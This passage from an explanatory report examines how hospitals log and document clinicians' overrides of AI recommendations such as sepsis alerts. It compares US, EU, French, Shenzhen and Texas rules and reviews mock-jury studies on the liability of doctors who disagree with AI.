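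Those instructions are also what would most likely make recording override reasons compulsory. If the maker of a sepsis model tells hospitals to record why clinicians reject its alerts, a hospital that doesn't is no longer using the model as instructed. Makers have some reason to include this requirement, because the Act requires them to collect data on how their products perform after sale. But a hospital choosing between similar products may prefer the one that makes less work for its doctors.

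### Dr A's override under both sets of rules

Suppose a hospital wants to list every AI recommendation that its doctors rejected in the past year, with their reasons. It does what the rules require and nothing more. The table shows what it could count on having for the night when Dr A dismissed the sepsis alert. The American columns cover only the certification criterion for decision support, and the European column assumes that the high-risk duties already apply:

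| What the list needs | US, written rule | US, trained model | EU, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert | Only if there is a feedback entry | No duty | Probably in the automatic log |
| Her decision to reject it | Only if there is a feedback entry | No duty | Only if the maker chose to log it |
| Her reason | Only if she gave one | No duty | No duty, unless the maker's instructions require it |
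| The patient | Not among the required fields | No duty | Not specified |
| A year's storage | No period set | No duty | Six months may be enough |

The hospital would fail the test under either set of rules. The American criterion is closer to what a reviewer needs because it includes the action taken and the user's comment, but it doesn't apply to the model that Dr A disagreed with. The European log would probably show that the model produced a score of 0.74 at 02:14, but it might show nothing about what Dr A did seventeen minutes later.

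The reason is partly technical. If the model runs on its maker's servers, the AI system finishes its work when it returns the score. Dr A dismisses the alert in the hospital's record system, a separate product from another company. The model's maker learns of her decision only if the record system sends it a CDS Hooks feedback message. The hospital's audit log may show the dismissal, but the AI Act doesn't clearly make that log part of the AI system's log. Each company could therefore keep the logs it has to keep without either log connecting the score with the decision.

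A hospital can close most of these gaps by contract. It would need the AI's maker and its record system's supplier to use a common identifier for each output, so that staff can match the score, the alert, the clinician's response and the patient. It would also have to store the model's version, let clinicians add an optional comment and keep these records until its patients' outcomes are known. None of this is technically difficult, and certified software in the US already has to do part of it for recommendations based on written rules.

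The European approach has one advantage over a log of dismissed alerts, which is that it can reveal disagreements when no alert fires. If the model gives a patient a reassuring score of 0.20 and Dr A starts antibiotics anyway, she has no alert to override. A system that logs every score would still have the 0.20, and the hospital could find the disagreement by comparing the score with her prescription, without her having to report it. The hospital would still have to ask her for the reason.

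## Whether AI output belongs in the patient's record

A log may preserve the sepsis score of 0.74, but the doctor who takes over in the morning may never see it. If the hospital puts the score in the patient's record, that doctor can read it, and so can the patient and, after a dispute, the lawyers. Some doctors would strongly prefer to keep the score out of the record.

### Thirteen emergency physicians and a list of diagnoses

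Sibbald, Abdulla and colleagues (2022), in *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*, held 14 interviews with 13 physicians, one of whom took part twice, at a teaching hospital in Hamilton, Canada. The physicians typically saw 12 to 15 new arrivals an hour, briefly assessing each patient, ordering the first tests and sending the patient to the right part of the department. During the last hour of a shift, a researcher typed the triage nurse's notes into Isabel, a program that lists possible diagnoses and flags the life-threatening ones. The physician saw the list on a tablet before meeting the patient and gave an interview straight after the shift.

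The physicians didn't mind if the program read the patient's record, but they didn't want it to add anything. Sibbald and colleagues write that the physicians "uniformly" opposed putting the program's list in the record, though only eight of the 13 made statements that supported this theme. Probably everyone who discussed the subject was against it, and the other five didn't bring it up.

The main reason was liability. One physician imagined dismissing a couple of the listed diagnoses as unlikely, then being held liable after a bad outcome because the AI had recommended considering them. The other reason was that a list in the record could lead to needless tests. For a 25-year-old with abdominal pain, Isabel had suggested intestinal ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to the bowel. Another physician saw Goodpasture's disease, a rare immune disorder, on a list and wondered whether to order blood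 tests for something the patient "absolutely" did not have.

The study is small, and each physician had used the program for only an hour or two. A long list is also the hardest kind of output to justify keeping in the record. Isabel's lists were based only on the triage notes and were meant to include diagnoses a doctor might not think of, so nearly every list would contain several that the doctor rejected. The same physicians might have objected less to a single risk score.

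*Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, a 2025 interview study, found that three of 20 professionals worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI recommendation. Two others expected AI to help them document the reasons for their decisions, which they thought would protect them. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* (Mostafapour, Fortier and colleagues, 2026) examined requests for advice to the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends about 95% of Canada's practising physicians. Only 46 of 12,135 advice cases between March 2023 and February 2025 were about AI, and many of those concerned software that drafts notes. Neither study shows how many clinicians today would accept AI output in the record.

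### Four policies

A hospital has roughly four options, and each affects the next clinician, the patient and a later reviewer differently:

| Policy | Next clinician | Patient | Later reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store every output | Sees all the advice, false alarms included | Can read it, perhaps before anyone explains it | Finds outputs that nobody answered, but not the reasons |
| Store only what the clinician approved | Gets one clear version and no hint of a disagreement | Reads only conclusions that a clinician stands behind | Has to look elsewhere for what the AI recommended |
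| Store a note of the output, its limits and the clinician's interpretation | Learns what the AI suggested and why a colleague disagreed | Can read the reasoning | Gets reasons, but only for outputs that someone wrote about |
| Store nothing in the record, keep an audit log | Learns nothing of the output | Is unlikely to learn of the output | Gets times and actions, seldom reasons, for as long as the log lasts |

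### Storing every output: the French draft guide

Two French authorities, the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS) for healthcare quality and the CNIL for data protection, have proposed keeping all AI output in the patient's record. HAS's *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (2026) recommends that hospitals systematically store the reports, annotations and images an AI system generates. These would go in a dedicated part of the record, marked with their source. This draft was open for consultation from 5 March to 16 April 2026, according to AP-HP's *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026), so the final recommendations may differ.

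AI results stored this way would last as long as the rest of the record. French hospitals generally keep records for 20 years after the patient's last visit, while the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. A reviewer who learns in 2029 that a woman has breast cancer could still find the AI mark that a radiologist rejected in 2026.

The dedicated section matters because of the volume of AI output. The sepsis model on the surgical ward calculates a score every fifteen minutes, or 96 a day for each patient, which is too many to put among the progress notes. If the scores were in a separate section, the morning physician could look at the trend and might discover that the score kept rising after Dr A dismissed the alert. But she would have to remember to open the section, and a high score could bias her before she had examined the patient.

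A stored output doesn't show whether anyone read it. If the record gave only the time of the score, 02:14, Dr A could appear to have ignored a warning for the seventeen minutes before the alert reached her screen. HAS would reduce this problem by also having hospitals record whether the clinician took the AI result into account and what she then decided.

For open disagreements, HAS suggests a procedure "where necessary". The procedure could require clinicians to note in the patient's record that they departed from the AI's result and give their medical or human reasons. The hospital could also collect these cases to look for bias in the software. Including human reasons is sensible, because a patient's fear of a treatment can justify a different choice even when the AI's calculation is correct.

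### Storing the approved version: the Shenzhen rules

The Shenzhen hospital that files only the physician's version has unusually detailed rules, described in *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). When a language model makes a diagnosis in traditional Chinese medicine, software first compares it with the patient's symptoms and laboratory results, and raises an alert if they don't fit. A physician with at least three years' experience in the specialty then accepts, changes or rejects the diagnosis. Nurses may turn down the AI's reminders, such as one to take vital signs, but must consult a physician before overriding a diagnosis or treatment.

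The published rules expressly require a physician to give a reason only when she changes the AI's diagnosis, not when she rejects it and writes her own. The hospital's log would show the rejection, but a reviewer might learn less from it than from a small correction that came with a reason.

The morning physician gets a tidy record, which helps on a busy ward. But neither she nor the patient can tell that the software and her colleague disagreed, and a disagreement is often a good reason to look again.

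Under this policy, the record also doesn't show which diagnoses came from the AI. Suppose the hospital discovers in June that the model has been confusing two conditions since March. The diagnoses that physicians accepted from the model look the same in the records as those they reached alone, so staff would have to match the AI system's log with the records to find the affected patients. HAS proposes a standard sentence for reports that would make this search much easier by naming the AI system, its version and the doctor who approved the document.

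Under Shenzhen's liability rules, a clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for any resulting harm, and the published wording makes no exception for an override that seemed reasonable at the time. If she follows the verification procedure and accepts a wrong recommendation, she is still responsible for the decision, but the developers may be liable for a proven flaw in the algorithm. When the AI and the clinician are both wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review who should bear the liability. A cautious physician could reasonably conclude that accepting the AI's recommendations is safer for her. Peng and colleagues mainly report results on nursing time, costs and patient satisfaction, which don't show whether physicians accept recommendations for this reason.

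### Storing a note, or only a log

A note that puts the AI output in context takes more work but gives the next clinician more information. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, recommend such a note when a patient-specific AI prediction or conversation contributes to consent or treatment. The record should then identify the output the clinician reviewed, its main limitations and the clinician's interpretation.

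Koliou and colleagues would require more documentation as the AI gains influence. For example, if a tool for patients deciding about bowel surgery shows a plain-language leaflet, the hospital should keep the approved text and the version it released. If the tool also estimates a patient's individual risk of complications, the hospital should record the estimate, its uncertainty, the model's version, the source of the input data and the clinician's interpretation. If it ranks the treatments, the hospital should also record the basis for the ranking and how it influenced the decision. Koliou and colleagues developed this scheme from the literature and their own discussions, and nobody has yet tested it in practice.

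*The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, from the professional association of British colorectal surgeons, similarly calls for records to state the role and extent of AI in decisions and treatment. It cites guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK. Such a record would show that AI was used, but not necessarily whether the surgeon disagreed with it.

The "main limitations" are the difficult part of such a note to write. A night physician seldom knows how well the sepsis model performs on surgical patients, and American record systems will soon not be required to supply the model cards that might have told her. She can still record a limitation she notices in the patient's case, such as a recent steroid dose that the score may not account for.

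If the hospital keeps only an audit log, nobody has to write anything, and the morning physician can form her opinion without the AI's influence. This is close to what the physicians in Hamilton wanted. But she receives no warning, and a reviewer has only a list of clicks to work from. If the AI runs on its maker's servers, the hospital may not even hold the detailed log. HAS recommends that hospitals secure access to this log in the contract.

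A hospital should probably combine these policies. It could store all outputs in a separate section for as long as it keeps the patient's record, and ask for a short note only when a clinician rejects advice about something serious. Reviewers could then see even the outputs that nobody wrote about, and the next clinician would have an explanation for the disagreements most likely to matter.

### How a rejected diagnosis becomes part of the history

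According to an editorial in the AMA Journal of Ethics' *Electronic Health Record Evolution* (2025), much of the information in today's records comes from other notes or templates, and some of it is wrong. Clinicians could also copy a rejected AI diagnosis from one note to another.

On the surgical ward, a predicted risk might become a recorded diagnosis without anyone lying. The record system files "high sepsis risk" beside Dr A's note. The next day, a trainee preparing for the ward round writes "possible sepsis overnight". The discharge summary lists "sepsis" among the complications. Two years later, a doctor at another hospital reads that the patient has had sepsis after surgery. Like the other later readers, she hasn't seen Dr A's reasons, and she may give antibiotics sooner than she otherwise would.

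Software can make this worse. A language model that summarises the chart may repeat "possible sepsis". A prediction model that uses past diagnoses could then raise the patient's estimated risk at his next admission because of an earlier model's false alarm. Copying text within records is common, but how often any of this happens with AI output is unknown.

A source mark like the one HAS proposes would help by identifying the result as AI output, as long as the mark stays attached when someone copies the text. If a clinician rejected the result, the reader needs to know that too. The record system could show "rejected by Dr A, 02:31" with the score and keep rejected diagnoses out of the patient's problem list and discharge summary. The radiology standard AIRA already does something similar for images.

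Keeping only approved output in the record prevents this error, but it does not stop a clinician from accepting a wrong AI diagnosis. That diagnosis then enters the record under her name, and colleagues have even less reason to question it when they copy it.

### What American patients can read

In the United States, patients can often read their notes and test results as soon as clinicians can. A federal rule under the 21st Century Cures Act requires timely access to most of the information in electronic records. Patients often see results before a clinician has interpreted them, according to the AMA Journal of Ethics.

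In a case discussed in the journal, a hospital patient reads in his X-ray report that he has a lung nodule, looks it up online and asks for a CT scan. The doctor spends fifteen minutes explaining that the nodule was there five years ago and hasn't changed, but the patient still looks worried.

The case suggests what could happen if a hospital put every AI output where patients can read it, although it involved no AI. Software might label a blood vessel as a 6 mm nodule, and the radiologist, recognising the vessel, would leave the nodule out of her report. The patient would then see a nodule in the AI output that the report doesn't mention. If the product were as prone to false alarms as the Epic sepsis model, most of the sepsis alerts that patients read would be false.

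The federal rule lets a hospital withhold information when this is "reasonable and necessary to prevent harm", but this exception is a poor basis for hiding AI output in general. The commentary on the case urges clinicians to use the exception thoughtfully and only when necessary. It cites surveys in which most patients preferred to see results immediately and few became more worried. Patients with abnormal results were more likely to worry, which is a reason to explain a rejected AI finding in the record, for example with "The software marked this as a nodule, but it is a blood vessel."

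If a hospital stores the output in another database instead of the patient's record, patients may still be able to obtain it under their general right to information about predictive tools. But they would first have to know that the hospital had used one.

### What French law gives doctors and patients

Article L4001-3 of France's Public Health Code, which came from the 2021 bioethics law, deals with access to AI results. *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, calls France a pioneer for adopting it. The law covers medical devices with algorithms trained on large amounts of data, so it would apply to a trained sepsis model sold as a medical device but not to an alert built from written rules.

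A professional who decides to use such a device must make sure that the patient knows about it and, where relevant, is told the resulting interpretation. *Amendement n° 1042* (Berta, 2021), which the National Assembly adopted, contained nearly the final wording. The professionals concerned must also have access to the patient data the algorithm used and the results it produced.

This would make it difficult for a French hospital to keep the sepsis score only in a log that treating doctors can't open. The physician who takes over from Dr A is presumably one of the "professionals concerned". But the article doesn't require the hospital to put the score in the patient's record or to record that Dr A rejected it. Earlier wording, also under Berta's name, would have made the AI's actions traceable and let the health minister decide how long hospitals keep the data. Parliament left that wording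 out of the final article.

The article gives patients a weaker right than it gives doctors. Patients are entitled to learn of the interpretation, which could mean the doctor's conclusion without the score behind it. European data-protection law also gives them a general right to obtain their personal data, which would presumably include a stored risk score about a named patient. In February 2026, HAS noted that the detailed rules for applying L4001-3 were still in preparation, almost five years after the Assembly's vote, and urged hospitals not to wait for them. In April, HAS (2026) published a leaflet telling patients that professionals must inform them when they use AI in their care.

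### What Texas doctors have to review

Texas regulates the use of AI in medical records more directly, but does not require any particular one of the four policies. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 1, 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they stay within the scope of their licence, the use is not otherwise illegal, and they review all records created with AI according to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell their patients that they use AI.

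The bill as first introduced in the Texas Legislature was stricter, and would have required practitioners to check that information from the AI was accurate for the particular patient before entering it in the record. That would have pushed hospitals towards storing only approved output, since Dr A could hardly have certified a sepsis warning as accurate while rejecting it. The final law requires a review of "records created with artificial intelligence", which certainly includes a note that AI drafted but may not include a score in a side window.

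The law doesn't require practitioners to store a rejected recommendation or explain why they rejected it. The state can seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation of the law and $25,000 for each deliberate one, and more if someone uses protected health information for financial gain. After three violations, a practitioner can also lose their licence. *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, from TMLT, a liability insurer for doctors in the state, describes its members' duties as disclosure and review, both of which a doctor could carry out without recording any disagreement with the AI.

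### When AI drafts the assessment

An AI-written draft of a visit note contains a recommendation if it includes a diagnosis or a plan. If the draft reads "probable pneumonia, start antibiotics" and the doctor deletes the line, she has rejected that recommendation without dismissing an alert, and the signed note won't show that the line existed. Hospitals that discard drafts have therefore chosen, perhaps without realizing it, to store only the AI output that doctors approve.

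Some of the doctors who contacted the Canadian Medical Protective Association asked whether drafts and recordings held outside the record system counted as part of the medical record, and whether they would have to hand them over on request. Mostafapour and colleagues report these questions but give no general answer, which would depend on local law.

Doctors correct these drafts. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, and 44% of the 141 current users said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. The figures don't separate wrong diagnoses from misheard names, so they can't show how often doctors disagree with a drafted assessment.

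Castro (2026), in *AI in clinical documentation*, argues that no AI recommendation should carry authority until a person has explicitly attested to it. Castro also wants AI text clearly labeled and audit trails that show whether the person really engaged with it. Castro, a physician, is right that clicking "sign" is weak evidence of thought, though an extra attestation could easily become one more click. HAS has a more practical rule for AI-drafted reports, that someone who wasn't at the consultation, such as a medical secretary, shouldn't approve the draft because they can't tell what the AI invented.

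Keeping every draft would create a second, unreliable version of each visit. To learn from doctors' corrections, a hospital could keep only their changes to the diagnosis and plan, along with the model's version, and store them outside the clinical notes.

### Whether a written reason is easier to defend

David Bates, a professor of medicine at Harvard, supports Dean Sittig's argument that a written reason shows the clinician thought about the advice. In Kusterbeck's article, Bates says the best safe practice is to document why a recommendation doesn't suit the specific patient. He also thinks emergency doctors are generally in a better position in malpractice cases with decision aids than without them, which is the opposite of what the physicians in Hamilton feared.

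Both professors give expert opinions and don't report how such notes have fared in lawsuits. Still, leaving the AI output out of the record helps a doctor only if it can't be found elsewhere. Dr A's hospital has an audit log showing that she dismissed the alert after eleven seconds. Whether a lawyer could obtain the log is a separate legal question, but if one did, a note about the late painkiller and the steroid would be the only evidence from that night of what she was thinking. Mock-jury experiments have tested how jurors react to a doctor who disagreed with an AI.

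The main objection to requiring a written reason for every override is the time it takes. A triage physician in Hamilton who sees 15 patients an hour has four minutes for each. If the software lists eight unlikely diagnoses and she spends thirty seconds explaining why she rejects each one, she uses all four minutes. Clinicians override most alerts, so this rule would mostly produce explanations for ignoring bad advice.

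Requiring notes also encourages doctors to write them defensively. A hospital could set its record system to insert "AI recommendation reviewed and considered" into every note, and the phrase would soon mean as little as "physician approved override" did in the Saudi hospitals. Some doctors might order a needless test to avoid writing the explanation.

Bates accepts that doctors override many recommendations in a shift, and considers overrides particularly worth documenting when the stakes are high, as with a possible stroke or heart attack. This is a reasonable compromise, but it could make a missing note look careless in a case that seemed minor at the time. A hospital can reduce that risk with a written policy on which overrides need an explanation. A doctor who overrode a trivial drug warning without writing a note could then point to the policy.

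### How to word the note

Many reasons for disagreeing with the software are short. Bates's examples include a patient who has already taken two drugs together without trouble, and a recommended pregnancy test for a patient who has had a hysterectomy. "No pregnancy test, previous hysterectomy" is a complete explanation, and it gives the next clinician a fact that the software apparently lacked.

The sepsis alert deserves more. Dr A could write:

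> Sepsis score 0.74 at 02:14. I saw it at 02:31, after examining him. Pulse 112 with severe pain, painkiller late. Steroid given during operation, which may explain the white cell count. No fever, wound clean. Sepsis unlikely at present. Painkiller ordered, recheck at 04:00. If pulse still fast once pain is controlled, take cultures and reconsider antibiotics.

This entry identifies the output, a possible limitation and her interpretation, which is what Koliou and colleagues ask for. The words "after examining him" show that she saw the patient before the score, which helps a reviewer judge how much the AI influenced her. The last sentence is the most useful to colleagues. If the painkiller works but the pulse stays at 112, her explanation has failed, and the nurse at four o'clock can see what should happen next.

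"Sepsis unlikely at present" is better than "no sepsis", because she could not be sure of that at 02:31. "Alert noted, disagree" would show that she saw the warning but not why she disagreed with it. A remark such as "the score has been odd all week" belongs in feedback to the software team, which can investigate it. In the patient's record, the next doctor would learn little about the patient from it, and it could alarm the patient who reads it.

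The note also has to be accurate. If Dr A had dismissed the alert out of habit and worked out her reasons only after the patient deteriorated, she should record them in a later entry with the correct time. The audit log shows when she opened the alert and when she signed the note, so a backdated explanation could damage her defence far more than a missing one.

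## Mock-jury experiments on doctors who disagreed with AI

Experts who tell doctors to write down their reasons are partly guessing how jurors will react to a doctor who disagreed with AI. Real verdicts can't yet settle this, because most malpractice cases end in private settlements and the rest take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Researchers have therefore given invented cases to members of the public and asked them to judge the doctor. People tended to be harsher on a doctor who rejected correct AI advice. In one case, though, most of this added harshness disappeared when they learned how often the AI was wrong, or that the doctor had formed an opinion before seeing its answer.

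### A missed brain bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University published one of these experiments in the journal NEJM AI in May 2025. According to 2 Minute Medicine, they recruited 1,334 adults in the United States, aged 18 to 89, whose main language was English. 652 participants read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed, and 682 read about a missed lung cancer. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient or the patient's family.

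The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions of the case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who sided with the patient:

| What the participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
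| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI had found what she missed, the share of mock jurors who sided against her rose by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 13 for the cancer. When the AI had missed it too, the share fell slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

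Missed findings were hard to defend long before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse a specialist who missed it. This is a form of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was easier to foresee than it was. If AI marked the abnormality, the radiologist's position is worse, because the mark was there before the patient came to harm.

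In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein offers another explanation, suggesting that people think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". If so, evidence that the AI makes mistakes should help the radiologist, as it did in the brain-bleed case.

### What an error rate tells a juror

The participants who received an error rate saw one of two figures. The false discovery rate is the share of the AI's positive results that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of its negative results that are wrong. Suppose the software reads 1,000 head scans, flags 100 and clears 900:

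| AI result | Scans with bleeding | Scans without bleeding | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 | False discovery rate: 50 ÷ 100 = 50% |
| Cleared | 9 | 891 | False omission rate: 9 ÷ 900 = 1% |

Bernstein and colleagues used these rates. The product found 50 of the 59 bleeds and raised a false alarm on only about 5% of the scans without bleeding. Because bleeding is uncommon, half of its flags were still wrong (a 50% false discovery rate). At a hospital where only ten of every 1,000 scans show bleeding, equally good software would have a false discovery rate of about 86%.

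A juror who hears only that the AI found the bleed may assume the radiologist dismissed a reliable warning. Once the juror knows that half of such warnings are false, rejecting one looks like an ordinary part of the job. In the brain-bleed case, this information cut the share of mock jurors who sided against the radiologist from 72.9% to 48.8%, which was not significantly different from the share when no AI was used.

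When participants learned the AI's false omission rate, the share who sided against a radiologist who had agreed with the AI fell from 50% to 34%. A low rate helps the radiologist because, if software that seldom misses a bleed missed this one, the bleed was probably hard to see.

The evidence from the cancer case is much weaker. The share against the radiologist was about six and seven points lower with the two error rates. With around 136 people reading each version, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers suggested that participants may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes differently.

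It is also debatable whether a 50% false discovery rate should excuse the radiologist. It means that a flagged patient has an even chance of bleeding in the brain, which is a good reason to look at the scan again. A lawyer for the patient would presumably make this argument, but the participants didn't hear it.

The researchers think that hearing that the AI makes mistakes may also make people more forgiving of human error. They tested only one value of each rate, so they can't tell whether participants used the number or just reacted to being told that AI can be wrong. If the number matters, more accurate software would weaken the defence. For example, a radiologist who dismissed a flag from a product that is right 95% of the time might not want the jury to hear that figure.

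The false discovery rate that matters most in a dispute is probably the one at the radiologist's own hospital, since a maker's published figure may come from patients among whom bleeding is more common. The hospital can estimate its own rate if it has kept the AI's outputs and checked a random sample of them. The outside validation of the Epic Sepsis Model found that only 12% of alerts were correct, which is a false discovery rate of 88%. A physician who had dismissed one of those alerts would want the jury to know that rate, and the record of her disagreement may be part of the data that help to defend her decision.

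### Reading the scan before seeing the AI result

The same team published a second experiment, on the radiologist's way of working, in Nature Health on 10 March 2026. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) explains that the treating doctor wanted to give t-PA, a drug that can make a brain bleed worse, and ordered a CT scan to rule out bleeding. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

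In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the AI result, and reached the same wrong conclusion each time.

| How the radiologist read the scan | Participants | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after the AI flag | 142 | 106 (74.7%) |
| Before and after the AI flag | 140 | 74 (52.9%) |

The difference is about 22 percentage points, and the counts are compatible with a true difference of roughly 11 to 33 points. In the second version, the share of jurors against her was close to the 56.3% from the earlier experiment without AI, even though she had read the scan wrong twice, which jurors might have held against her. That comparison is only suggestive, because the second experiment had no version without AI.

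The two versions differed in more than one way. A radiologist who reads before and after the flag looks at the scan twice, and she also forms an opinion that the AI could not have influenced. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an earlier preprint, acknowledges in its abstract that either could explain the result. A third version, in which the radiologist looked twice but only after the flag, would have helped to separate the two explanations. A hospital could ask radiologists to reread flagged scans if the second look impresses jurors, but it would have to hide the AI result at first if the independent opinion matters more.

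### Putting a time on the first opinion

The participants could take it as fact that the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the flag. In a real lawsuit she might have to prove it, perhaps years later, about one scan among thousands. A hospital that wants this protection for its staff should therefore save the first opinion with a time, before the software reveals its result:

| Time | Entry |
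|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | First reading saved: no bleeding |
| 14:02:11 | AI result displayed: suspected bleeding |
| 14:04:35 | Second reading saved: no bleeding, bright area is calcium |

The times prove little unless the system hid the AI result until 14:02:11 and prevented anyone from editing the first reading afterwards. Even then, if the software moves suspicious scans to the top of the worklist, the radiologist can guess what it found before she opens the scan. The German breast-screening system had a milder version of this problem, because radiologists could see which scans lacked a "normal" tag.

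In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes the choice as a trade-off. Reading everything twice takes longer but should lower the risk of liability for a missed finding, and each practice has to decide which matters more. The German arrangement takes less time because the radiologist looks again only if the software's result differs from hers. It is unknown whether jurors would give her the same credit for this, but in the case the experiment describes, she would have done exactly the same things under either arrangement.

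Saving the radiologist's first opinion would also help safety review. Bernstein says the team's work has shown that a wrong AI result can lead radiologists to make errors they did not make without it. With a log of the readings from before and after the radiologist saw the AI result, reviewers could find these errors.

For the same reason, a recorded first opinion could hurt a radiologist in court. Suppose her first reading was "possible bleed", the software found nothing, and she changed her report to "no bleeding". If the patient did have a bleed, the log would show that she suspected it and changed her report after seeing the software's result. The experiments didn't include such a case. According to AJMC, nobody knows whether a double read lowers liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

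### Doctors who followed bad advice

Bernstein's experiments concern something a radiologist failed to see. Doctors also disagree with AI about treatment, where jurors can compare the decision with what other doctors normally do. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment on treatment decisions that used an invented case. A hospital's AI system recommends a dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or 4,500 mg, five times as much. The doctor either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose.

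The patient came to harm in all four versions, so the AI's advice was bad when the doctor followed it and good when the doctor rejected it. The analysis covered 1,356 participants, who rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 for *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, and added participants from Germany. German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court itself appoints, so the team recruited physicians as well as members of the public. The table gives the average ratings from both studies:

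| Participants | AI advised standard dose, doctor followed | AI advised standard dose, doctor rejected | AI advised high dose, doctor followed | AI advised high dose, doctor rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

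Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to use the standard dose and instead gave five times that amount of a toxic drug. When the AI recommended the fivefold dose, a doctor who rejected the advice gave the standard treatment, yet in the 2020 study received a slightly lower rating than one who followed it. In the later study, the two ratings did not differ significantly in any group. Legal scholars had worried that negligence law would punish doctors for following unusual AI advice, and these results suggest that the worry was exaggerated.

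Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to follow AI would grow as its use became more common, but among Americans it seems to have shrunk. The gap between following and rejecting standard advice was 1.9 points in 2020 and 0.7 in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their later result as a replication, which is accurate for the overall pattern but not for the size of the gap. Differences between the samples may explain part of this. The later study excluded nearly half of its American participants because they didn't finish or failed attention checks.

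The German physicians were more lenient than either public sample, and rated a doctor who followed the AI equally well whichever dose it had recommended. They worked at four university hospitals and may not resemble the specialists courts appoint. But their ratings are a reason to doubt that having experts judge the doctor would remove the penalty for disagreeing with AI.

Dr A's override of the sepsis alert resembles rejecting standard advice, because blood cultures and antibiotics are a normal response to suspected sepsis. Her plan to treat the pain and check again at four was far less drastic than a fivefold overdose, so the experiment probably exaggerates the risk to someone in her position. Participants also rated how reasonable the doctors were and did not reach verdicts. In 2023, even the doctors who rejected standard advice scored above the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned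 slightly towards calling them reasonable.

### Other people to blame

In both of Bernstein's experiments, participants answered questions only about the radiologist. A participant who thought the hospital had bought poor software, or had given the radiologist too little time, had no way to say so. The experiments therefore can't show how jurors would divide the blame between the doctor, the hospital and the software's maker.

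In a 2025 article in JAMA Health Forum, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and a co-author argue that too much of the responsibility for using AI correctly falls on the doctor. Hospitals are adopting AI faster than lawmakers can regulate it, and they expect doctors to use it to avoid mistakes while also knowing when it is wrong. A doctor can err by trusting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. The article describes this as "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians" (quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, 2025). It also cites research in which people regarded physicians as more liable than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators when care involving AI went wrong.

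Patil, Myers and their co-author predict more burnout and perhaps more errors. In *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (McCombs School of Business, 2025), Patil says the unrealistic expectation makes doctors hesitate and threatens patient care. Their article is an argument and doesn't measure these effects. The burden isn't entirely new, because doctors have always had to decide when to trust a laboratory result or a colleague's opinion. But a doctor can ask a colleague for reasons, and she may have to judge the software's answer without any.

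They propose that hospitals carry more of the burden. A hospital could give doctors checklists for evaluating AI advice, train them on simulated cases, and track patients' outcomes to learn where the software helps and where it fails, then share those lessons with the doctors. The tracking would depend on the kind of records that a patient's lawyer might also read.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports an experiment outside medicine that suggests how blame could move onto the person using the software. In it, 199 Americans divided the fault for accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the organisation that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The cases included a weight-loss plan and a loss of data. About a third of the participants gave the AI some of the blame. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault,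 and asked them to divide the blame again. The AI's share often went to the user and the victim. In a hospital, the user would usually be the doctor. Jurors might treat a trained professional differently from an ordinary user, but the result fits the concern that a doctor may end up with blame that people first assigned to the software.

### From an online answer to a verdict

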